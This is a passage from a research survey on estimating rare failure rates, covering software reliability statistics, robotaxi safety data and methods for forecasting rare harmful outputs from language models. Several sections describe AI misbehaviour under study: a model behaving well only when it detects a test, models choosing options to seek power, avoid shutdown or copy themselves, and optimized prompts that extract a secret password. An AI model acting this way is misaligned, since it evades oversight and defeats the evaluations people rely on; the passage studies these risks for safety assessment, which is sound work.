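The last column is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors can seldom defend a complete prior distribution, so they state only the few beliefs they have evidence for. The calculation then finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

In the simplest case that Bishop and colleagues consider, an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. The least favourable prior puts 99 percent of the belief at exactly 5 in 10,000 and 1 percent at certain failure, which gives an average failure probability of about 1 in 95. Just 50 demands without a failure reduce this to 5.73 in 10,000, because a system that always fails could not have passed them. Further testing cannot bring the figure below 5 in 10,000, because the prior puts all of the expert's favourable belief at that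 value.

The expert can get below this floor only by claiming some probability of perfection. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and considers it possible for simple enough software. Bishop and colleagues suspect that engineers would find it easier to argue that a simple, formally verified program may be entirely correct than that a complex one has a tiny but nonzero failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini see good development practice as evidence for perfection rather than for any particular failure rate, because its purpose is to leave no bugs.

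The method's developers concede that many of its results are too pessimistic to use. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻³ from prior belief alone, an expert would need 99.91 percent confidence that the true probability is no higher than 10⁻⁴. Zhao suggests that very conservative results can still be used to warn regulators when someone makes the same claim with less rigorous reasoning. The worst case also depends on what is being estimated, so a conservative failure rate for the next demand does not give a conservative probability of surviving the next million. Bishop and colleagues warn against calculating that probability by raising one minus the failure rate to the millionth power.

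Evidence for the priors is scarce too. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such records, a claimed 50 percent chance of perfection is mostly opinion, and a conclusion about a long period of use can be little stronger than that opinion.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the whole approach for most software because the chance of success is not the same on every run. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it would pass 65,535 tests in a row and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years before failing. These are good objections to treating runs as independent trials, and they mean a clean record can be even weaker evidence than the formulas suggest.

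### Driverless cars

Driverless cars became the best-known test of these ideas because their death rate can be compared with that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

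These durations depend on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted the 8.8 billion miles but calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover them in 14 years. Companies can reduce the mileage itself by starting with strong evidence from other sources. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's question, and extends the method to tests that include failures because AI systems do fail on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the required testing feasible if confidence in the car is already fairly high.

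Waymo's robotaxis have since driven the kind of mileage that RAND thought impractical to accumulate before release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites company figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026.

That is more than enough to measure common outcomes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues that compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars' rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent lower than human drivers', and their rate of crashes reported to the police was 55 percent lower. After 56.7 million miles there were enough crashes to compare eleven types separately, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Such comparisons are possible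 only for companies that publish their mileage.

Whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers remains unsettled. At RAND's benchmark rate, human drivers would cause an average of 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have an 11 percent chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet's death rate is lower. Reaching that confidence would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one. The benchmark is also uncertain, since the national figure includes motorcycles and roads that robotaxis may never use.

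The miles also come from more than one system. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counts 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, across three software versions. On Daniels and Tudor's strict view, the count of failure-free miles restarts with each version unless the developer can justify carrying it over.

Fleet data also show that total harm can rise while a failure rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold over the same period, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from industry figures, but the growth would have to be far smaller to reverse the result.

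### What carries over to AI models

Developers of language models can test much faster than Butler and Finelli could, because they can run thousands of copies at once and each trial may take seconds. But their systems are used much more widely than any aircraft. Suppose a developer would accept a 10 percent chance of one catastrophic failure in a year, at a billion uses a day. The failure rate would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per use, and showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 10¹³ trials without a failure. At one cent each, the trials would cost $100 billion, and the judge would have to be reliable over all ten trillion replies.

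The 10 percent in that example is arbitrary. Aviation has a numerical target, nuclear engineers derive one from the risk of the whole plant, and car makers can aim to beat human drivers. AI developers have no agreed target for a chatbot that both gives medical advice and writes code, so nobody can say how many trials without a failure would be enough.

Frequent updates make the evidence go out of date sooner. Evidence from an old version can support a new one, but only with an extra assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a car has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now be driven in spring and summer. The assessor has to state a probability that the failure rate will be no higher in the new conditions than in the old. The developer of a language model would likewise need a reason to believe that an update does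 not raise the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought that step-by-step improvement could justify such a belief only when the interactions between a system's parts are simple and well understood. This condition is hard to meet because retraining can change a neural network's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

A claim of perfection is implausible for a language model as a whole, because its inputs are open-ended. The claim might be more reasonable for a narrow failure, such as revealing a password the model has never had access to. Even then, a model that picks its words at random usually has some tiny chance of producing any given text. Zhao's "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so small that it is practically zero, would fit better, but it would need its own evidence.

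Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that when records don't show which kind of failure occurred, even deliberately conservative calculations can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A language model's pass rate omits the same information if the developer combines needless refusals and dangerous answers into one total.

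The British nuclear rule may be easier to apply to AI models than the statistics. A company could assume that its model fails at least once in 10,000 uses, whatever the tests found. Where that failure rate would be unacceptable, it would use the model only if a separate, simpler safeguard backed it up. Many uses of a chatbot have no such safeguard, because the reply goes straight to the person who asked.

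## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe by ordinary sampling

Engineers who test flight software can run it and watch what it does. Evaluators of a language model can also see the probability it gives each possible next word, if the developer lets them. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate failure rates that would otherwise take millions of trials to measure.

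### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it is a failure. Suppose this probability is 1 in 10,000. A test that sends the query once will almost certainly record a pass, but if a million people sent the same query, about 100 would get a failure.

Angell and colleagues looked for such queries among the 313 StrongREJECT requests. None contained a jailbreak, wording intended to get around a model's safety training. For each of their five models, the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to every request and counted the requests with at least one failure.

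| Model | Requests that failed with one reply, always taking the most probable word | Requests with at least one failure in 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

As the researchers sampled more replies, the number of requests on which Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, failed rose from one to 56. The ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers sampled few replies, but on more after 1,000 replies each.

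In the right-hand column, a request counts once whether 1 or 9,000 of its replies failed, so the column does not show a failure rate. If each of Llama-3.1-8B's failing requests had produced only one failed reply, 0.0074 percent of the model's replies would have failed. Each model's 3.13 million replies are also far from independent, because they answer only 313 requests.

False alarms by the judge could also have raised these counts. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would show a failure even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo-3-7B showed a failure on 17.9 percent of requests. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would probably have produced a higher figure. A rate of 2 in 100,000 could not explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent. But a judge may misread one model's style more often than another's,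 so someone would need to read a sample of the flagged replies to be sure.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million to within about 10 percent requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million replies to a single query. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing replies from a less safe version of the model, called the proposal model, and weighting each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model.

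Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives the reply x to some fixed query, and let h(x) be 1 if that reply is a failure and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible replies:

p = Σ P(x) h(x).

Let Q(x) be the probability that the proposal model gives the same reply. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

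The sum is now an average over replies from the proposal model. An evaluator can therefore sample n replies from the proposal model, give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and divide the total by n:

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ).

If a bad reply is 10,000 times as likely from the proposal model as from the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The evaluator calculates this weight by running the finished reply through both models and dividing the original model's probability for the reply by the proposal model's.

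In an ideal case, the original model fails once in a million replies, the proposal model fails on 10 percent, and every failure has the same weight, which must be 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal model contains about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the importance sampling estimate has a relative error of about 10 percent. Plain sampling has a relative error of √[(1 − p)/(np)], so it needs about 100 million replies to reach 10 percent, or 100,000 times as many.

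### What happens when the weights are unequal

The weights are equal only if the proposal model produces the original's failures in the same proportions but more often, and real proposal models don't do this. Suppose the original's one-in-a-million failures are half scam emails and half dangerous medical advice, while the proposal model writes scam emails in 9.99 percent of its replies and gives dangerous medical advice in 0.01 percent. Each medical failure then needs a weight about 1,000 times that of a scam email.

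With 1,000 replies, about 90 percent of runs contain no medical failure, and in those runs the estimate is about half the true value. Most of the other runs contain exactly one, which raises the estimate to about five and a half times the true value. The average over many runs is correct, but an evaluator who does only one run will nearly always get a wrong estimate.

If the proposal model never gives dangerous medical advice, every estimate will be about half the true value, and more sampling will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Repeating the procedure doesn't reveal the error, because each run produces a similar estimate. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to think that the less safe proposal model fails in all the ways the original does.

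Long replies make the weights more unequal because the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its words. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2 percent at every word, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 500-word reply differ by a factor of about 20,000. This is a serious obstacle for agents, whose records can run to many thousands of words.

### How much sampling the method saved

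Angell and colleagues made a range of less safe versions of each model by changing its internal calculations as it ran. A version that departs further from the original fails more often, but its replies are less like the original's, so the weights vary more. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that best reproduced the original's failures, and used that version for every request. In all five models, the chosen version gave more accurate estimates than the others they compared.

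With 1,000 replies per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked on two models with ordinary-looking questions, 20 that could lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that could lead it to make up facts. The reduction in replies was larger for flattery, which was rarer than fabrication.

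The efficiency gain of 10 to 20 times is far below the 100,000 times of the ideal case. One reason is unequal weights, and another is that the researchers could check their estimates against only 10,000 plain samples. Even 10 failures in 10,000 give a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.18 percent. The comparison left out requests with no failures, whose elicitation probabilities could be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. The method is mostly useful for estimating much smaller probabilities, for which the study has no independent check. One of its smallest published estimates, 5 in a trillion, could be wrong by a large factor without anyone noticing.

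### Rewording a request

Because the estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite each request in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model under test. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biological dangers, which left 309.

The rewrites often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective of the 25 rewrites raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19 percent. In plain sampling, the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce failures after fewer replies.

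A single wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails on a topic. If people used the original wording of that Phi-4 request and its 25 rewrites equally often, and only the most effective rewrite caused failures, the average failure rate would be about 0.7 percent, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A tenfold error in that estimate would barely change the average, so testing more wordings may predict total harm better than measuring one very accurately.

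### Predicting the worst unseen query

The researchers then used the estimates to make predictions about queries outside the test. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues randomly put 30 percent of their 7,725 rewrites into an evaluation set, estimated F from it, and predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were close to the actual worst cases.

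This was an easy test in two ways. The prediction set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, while a deployment may be millions of times as large. And if the researchers split the rewrites individually, as their description suggests, most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests in the evaluation set. Estimating F directly from the sample also has a limit. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, the formula predicts no chance that any new query will, whether there are 5,000 or a billion. Forecasts over many more queries need extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample.

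Angell and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside evaluators seldom have for commercial models. The judge can make mistakes, and a capable enough model might cause harm in ways the judge can't detect. The researchers tested only single exchanges, with models that don't write out their reasoning first. They would like to apply the method to a simulation of ordinary users, but typical harmless queries lead to failures so rarely that checking the results would have been impractical.

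### Sampling only from the original model

Importance sampling did less well when Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They ran Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 replies per estimate and averaged five runs. For the three kinds of request they report, the average estimate was off by 31, 44 and 129 percent.

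But the comparison may not have tested the method fairly. The elicitation probabilities were 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent, high enough to measure by plain sampling. At 2.6 percent, a single run of 1,024 plain samples would have a typical relative error of about 19 percent. Failures also made up only 2.3 percent of the importance samples for that request, so the supposedly less safe model was failing no more often than the original. The result shows that the method can fail when someone else sets it up, but not how well a properly tuned version would perform.

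Liu and colleagues' alternative, the weighted ensemble, samples every word from the original model. It starts many replies with equal weights that sum to 1, and pauses them at set points to group the unfinished replies that seem to be heading for similar outcomes. It then copies or drops replies until each group has about the same number, and divides each group's weight equally among its members. If 98 of 100 unfinished replies look like refusals and 2 do not, the next stage might continue 50 of each. Each refusal would then have a weight of 0.0196 and each of the others 0.0004. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the replies that count as failures.

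Bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues sorted the replies by the model's internal activity early on and by the judge's score later. On the three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 14 to 26 percent. The best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling in a test on a tiny story-writing model, where the true probability was about 1 in 80,000. This saving is useful, but it would not make one-in-a-billion failures measurable.

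The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the scoring rule changes. A proposal model built to produce one kind of failure may almost never produce another kind that evaluators later decide to count. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the judge's threshold for a toxic story and reusing the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the importance-sampling estimate was 58 percent too low, while most versions of the weighted ensemble were off by about 2 percent or less. A developer using importance sampling would have to repeat the sampling each time it revised its definition of harm.

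### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe version of the model, but without weighting individual replies. It blends the two models' scores for each next word, starting near the less safe model and moving in steps towards the original. It measures how often the blend fails at each step until failures become too rare to count. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends the line to estimate the original model's rate.

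A test on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, measured how well different methods separate requests that would fail at least once in 100,000 replies from requests that would not. Logit path extrapolation matched the accuracy of plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. It also beat a basic version of importance sampling that lacked the tuning Angell and colleagues used. The 30-fold figure isn't directly comparable with their figure of 10 to 20, because sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating a probability for each.

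The method assumes that the line stays straight where nobody has measured it. Suppose the failure rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent over a tenth of the path, and the original model is another four tenths away. Extending the line gives a rate of one in a million. If the slope over those four tenths is a fifth shallower, the true rate is about six in a million. The prediction will also be too low if the original model has failures that the less safe model doesn't share, because blending in more of the less safe model doesn't make those failures more common.

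Nobody has published a test of these methods on a model as large as those behind the largest assistants. Most of the tested models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A large developer could run such tests on its own models, since it has access to their parameters and often keeps less safe versions from earlier in training.

### Random inputs instead of random replies

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), treats the query as random. The model always gives its most probable next word, and the paper estimates how often a randomly generated input leads to one particular word. This is closer to a failure rate in use, which depends on the mix of queries, but the experiments differed greatly from real chatbot use. The models had one, two or four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen word fragments, and a "failure"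 was a single harmless word or fragment.

Wu and Hilton chose target words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running the model on more than 4 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually find no input that produces the target word.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested two ways to estimate how often a model produces a target word that is too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the word and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Activation extrapolation used the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often it would reach a state that produces the word. The better version of activation extrapolation split each record of activity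 into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,000 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling gave the best results, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling needs to find at least one input that causes a failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. We can't feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating all outputs as equally likely.

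*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found the same weakness in further experiments on small models. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high because the two parts were not independent.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one internal state in ten passes a low threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher threshold, and so on for six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method was usually more accurate than recombination when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates.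 A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer to overestimate the probability of failure.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton's study was part of a larger programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. The programme aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a neural network's structure, even if no one can find an input that causes it. In an example from ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once, and each is too large on one input in 100. If the 20 are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

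This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the 20 quantities are independent. If they always rose together, the probability would be 1 in 100. Engineers made a similar assumption when they multiplied the failure rates of separately written programs, and experiments proved them wrong.

An analyst can avoid assuming independence everywhere by following the whole distribution of inputs through the network. The analyst describes the activity in the first layer with a simple mathematical form, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, then calculates the closest description of the same form for each later layer. The distribution finally passes through a catastrophe detector, a second network that classifies the model's actions, and the estimate is the probability of a positive result. This method can in principle estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in any sample,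 but each approximation may discard the unusual activity that leads to a catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such estimates to identify a model that behaves well only when it detects a likely test. Such a model would occasionally misclassify a real situation as a test or the reverse, so its estimated probability of catastrophe should be higher than that of a harmless model. The estimate would not need to be precise to reveal the difference. However, the analyst would have to choose a very broad range of inputs to include those that might trigger harmful behavior, so the estimate would not be the failure rate in actual use, and multiplying it by the number of daily users would not give the expected harm.

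The programme also depends on a detector that no one yet knows how to build. It would have to catch most catastrophes while almost never raising a false alarm about a useful model. In the organisation's experiments up to 2024, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

A later aim of the Alignment Research Center is to do at least as well as plain sampling on any network, with the same amount of computation. Its *Competing with sampling* explains why knowing a network's structure might help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials, while estimating the three conditions separately would take roughly 3 million at minimum, enough to produce each condition once on average. The organisation expects the description of a real network's structure to be as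 large as the network and too complicated for people to read, so a computer program would have to find and use it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experimental success so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random, untrained parameters. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, which can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. It estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a relative error below 30 percent.

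In the rare-event test, these networks had at most four hidden layers and received inputs from a known bell-shaped distribution. The mathematics is manageable because their parameters are random, but training replaces some of that randomness with structure the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with inputs that have no mathematical description, such as the messages people send to a chatbot.

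## Forecasting the worst cases among many queries from a small test

An estimate of how often one query produces a failure applies only to that query. A deployed model also receives queries that no tester has written, and a few of them may be far more dangerous than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, published the main attempt so far to forecast how dangerous those few will be. Their method measures how often each of a few hundred queries produces a failure, called its elicitation probability, and extrapolates the trend among the highest probabilities to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

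The test doesn't have to contain any failures, because the elicitation probabilities show how close each query came to one.

### What the method forecasts

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries, each with its own elicitation probability:

- Worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold τ, such as 50 percent. It measures how common it is for a query to produce the failure routinely.
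- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model replies once to each query.

All three forecasts depend on Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The forecast of worst-query risk is Q(n) itself. To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers find the n at which Q(n) equals τ and take 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, using measured probabilities for ordinary queries and forecast probabilities for queries too rare to appear in the test.

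### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The researchers first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −2.63 for one in a million to −1.93 for one in a thousand and 0.37 for one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line with a negative slope a:

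log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution once it has been rescaled. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x the inner exponential is tiny, and because 1 − e^(−ε) is about ε when ε is tiny, the whole expression is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x.

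Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type, which the theory doesn't show. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a form of optimization, so it might follow a similar pattern.

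Even the Gumbel type would not guarantee a straight line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the most detailed follow-up, points out that the bell curve is of this type but has a curved tail on these axes. A line through its 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values puts the one-in-a-billion value at 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 6.0.

To fit the line, the researchers take the ten highest scores in a test of m queries. They treat the highest as the score that about 1/m of queries exceed, the next as the score that 2/m exceed, and so on, and fit a and b by least squares. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

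−log n = a × Q_ψ(n) + b, so Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues write this formula with −b instead of +b, apparently by mistake. Schwarzer and Niekum give the version above. Converting the score back to a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−e^(−Q_ψ(n))), so −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a) and shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase in n brings it to 2.25, and one more to about 1.69. The forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query is therefore 10^(−1.69), or about 2 percent. (The formula as printed would have given 99 percent.)

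The forecast depends heavily on the slope. Ten scores have only nine gaps between them, so even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best estimate of the slope is typically off by about a third. In this example, an error of that size has the same effect as getting the 1-in-1,000 probability wrong by a factor of two. The last column of the table assumes a billion queries a day and counts only failures from the riskiest 1 percent of queries.

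| Top 1-in-1,000 query | Top 1-in-100,000 query | Top one-in-a-billion query | Queries with a probability above 50% | Expected failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 9% | 1 in 3 quadrillion | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 29% | 1 in 98 billion | 5,400 |
| 0.2% | 5.9% | 56% | 1 in 380 million | 11,000 |

A small test can hardly forecast how often users will send a query that is more likely than not to cause a failure. At a billion queries a day, the top row implies one such query about every 8,000 years, the middle row one every 98 days, and the bottom row two or three a day.

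The expected number of failures varies only fourfold. Most of these failures come from queries that are slightly too rare for the test. In the middle row, queries rarer than 1 in 100,000 cause only about 6 percent of them. If the line holds, the method is therefore better suited to forecasting the total number of failures than how often a reliably dangerous prompt will turn up. Jones and colleagues did not report forecasts of the total.

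### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, such as how to culture a pathogen. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a key fact. The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic built them from, all now several generations old.

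Sampling thousands of replies to every query was impractical, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the fact. This understates the real elicitation probability because, as Angell and colleagues object, a model can reveal the same fact in many other words. Parulekar and Liu suggest basing the forecasts on more precise estimates, such as their own.

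Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, which they compared with results from much larger sets. Their baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
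|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 means that forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 2,500. A developer with a single test set would not know whether its forecast was fairly accurate or useless.

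The best-known result is that 86 percent of forecasts using 900 queries to predict the worst cases among 90,000 were within a factor of ten. In the most similar setting with detailed results, which used 1,000 queries instead of 900, the average error was still 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal model did so in 72 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum partly explain why the line tends to overestimate. The highest score in a test usually belongs to a rarer kind of query than its rank suggests, so the fitted line rises too fast on average, even if the true tail is straight.

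A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the replies that contained a key term. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. The researchers kept only topics on which none of the first 100 queries had an elicitation probability of 50 percent or more, since a developer would want a forecast in those cases. But the largest deployment in this experiment was 10,000 queries, and with at most 500 replies per query, the researchers could not measure probabilities as low as those in the main experiment.

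### Misaligned choices and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users arrive, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model.

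Those averages include many questions on which some system prompt in the test had already made the bad option the more likely one, so there was little left to forecast. On the other questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was much smaller. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The forecasts had their weakest results in a practical use, predicting whether a red-teamer with a fixed budget would find a more dangerous query by generating many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. They were right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues mention only the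 79 percent.

### Kinds of query that the test misses

The forecast assumes that the ten riskiest queries in the test belong to the same tail as the riskiest queries in deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, while a billion queries a day would include 100,000 of them. If the test missed them, the line would describe only the ordinary queries, even if it fitted those well.

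In an experiment of this kind, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small language model to keep a password secret and scored each prompt by the probability that the model would reveal it. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Forecasts of the worst cases in deployment were typically wrong by a factor of more than 50.

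This arrangement was designed to make the method fail, but the method also underestimated the worst cases on real prompts. The researchers used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

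These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. The forecasts came from only 44 prompts, fewer than in any of the Anthropic experiments, and picking the worst size for each model selects the largest errors. An offensive first word is also a poor measure of harm.

With larger tests, the errors often went the other way. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast the maximum among 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five risk scores. For most of these scores, this was probably because they were approaching an upper limit, while the forecast followed a straight line past it. For one score, again based on offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

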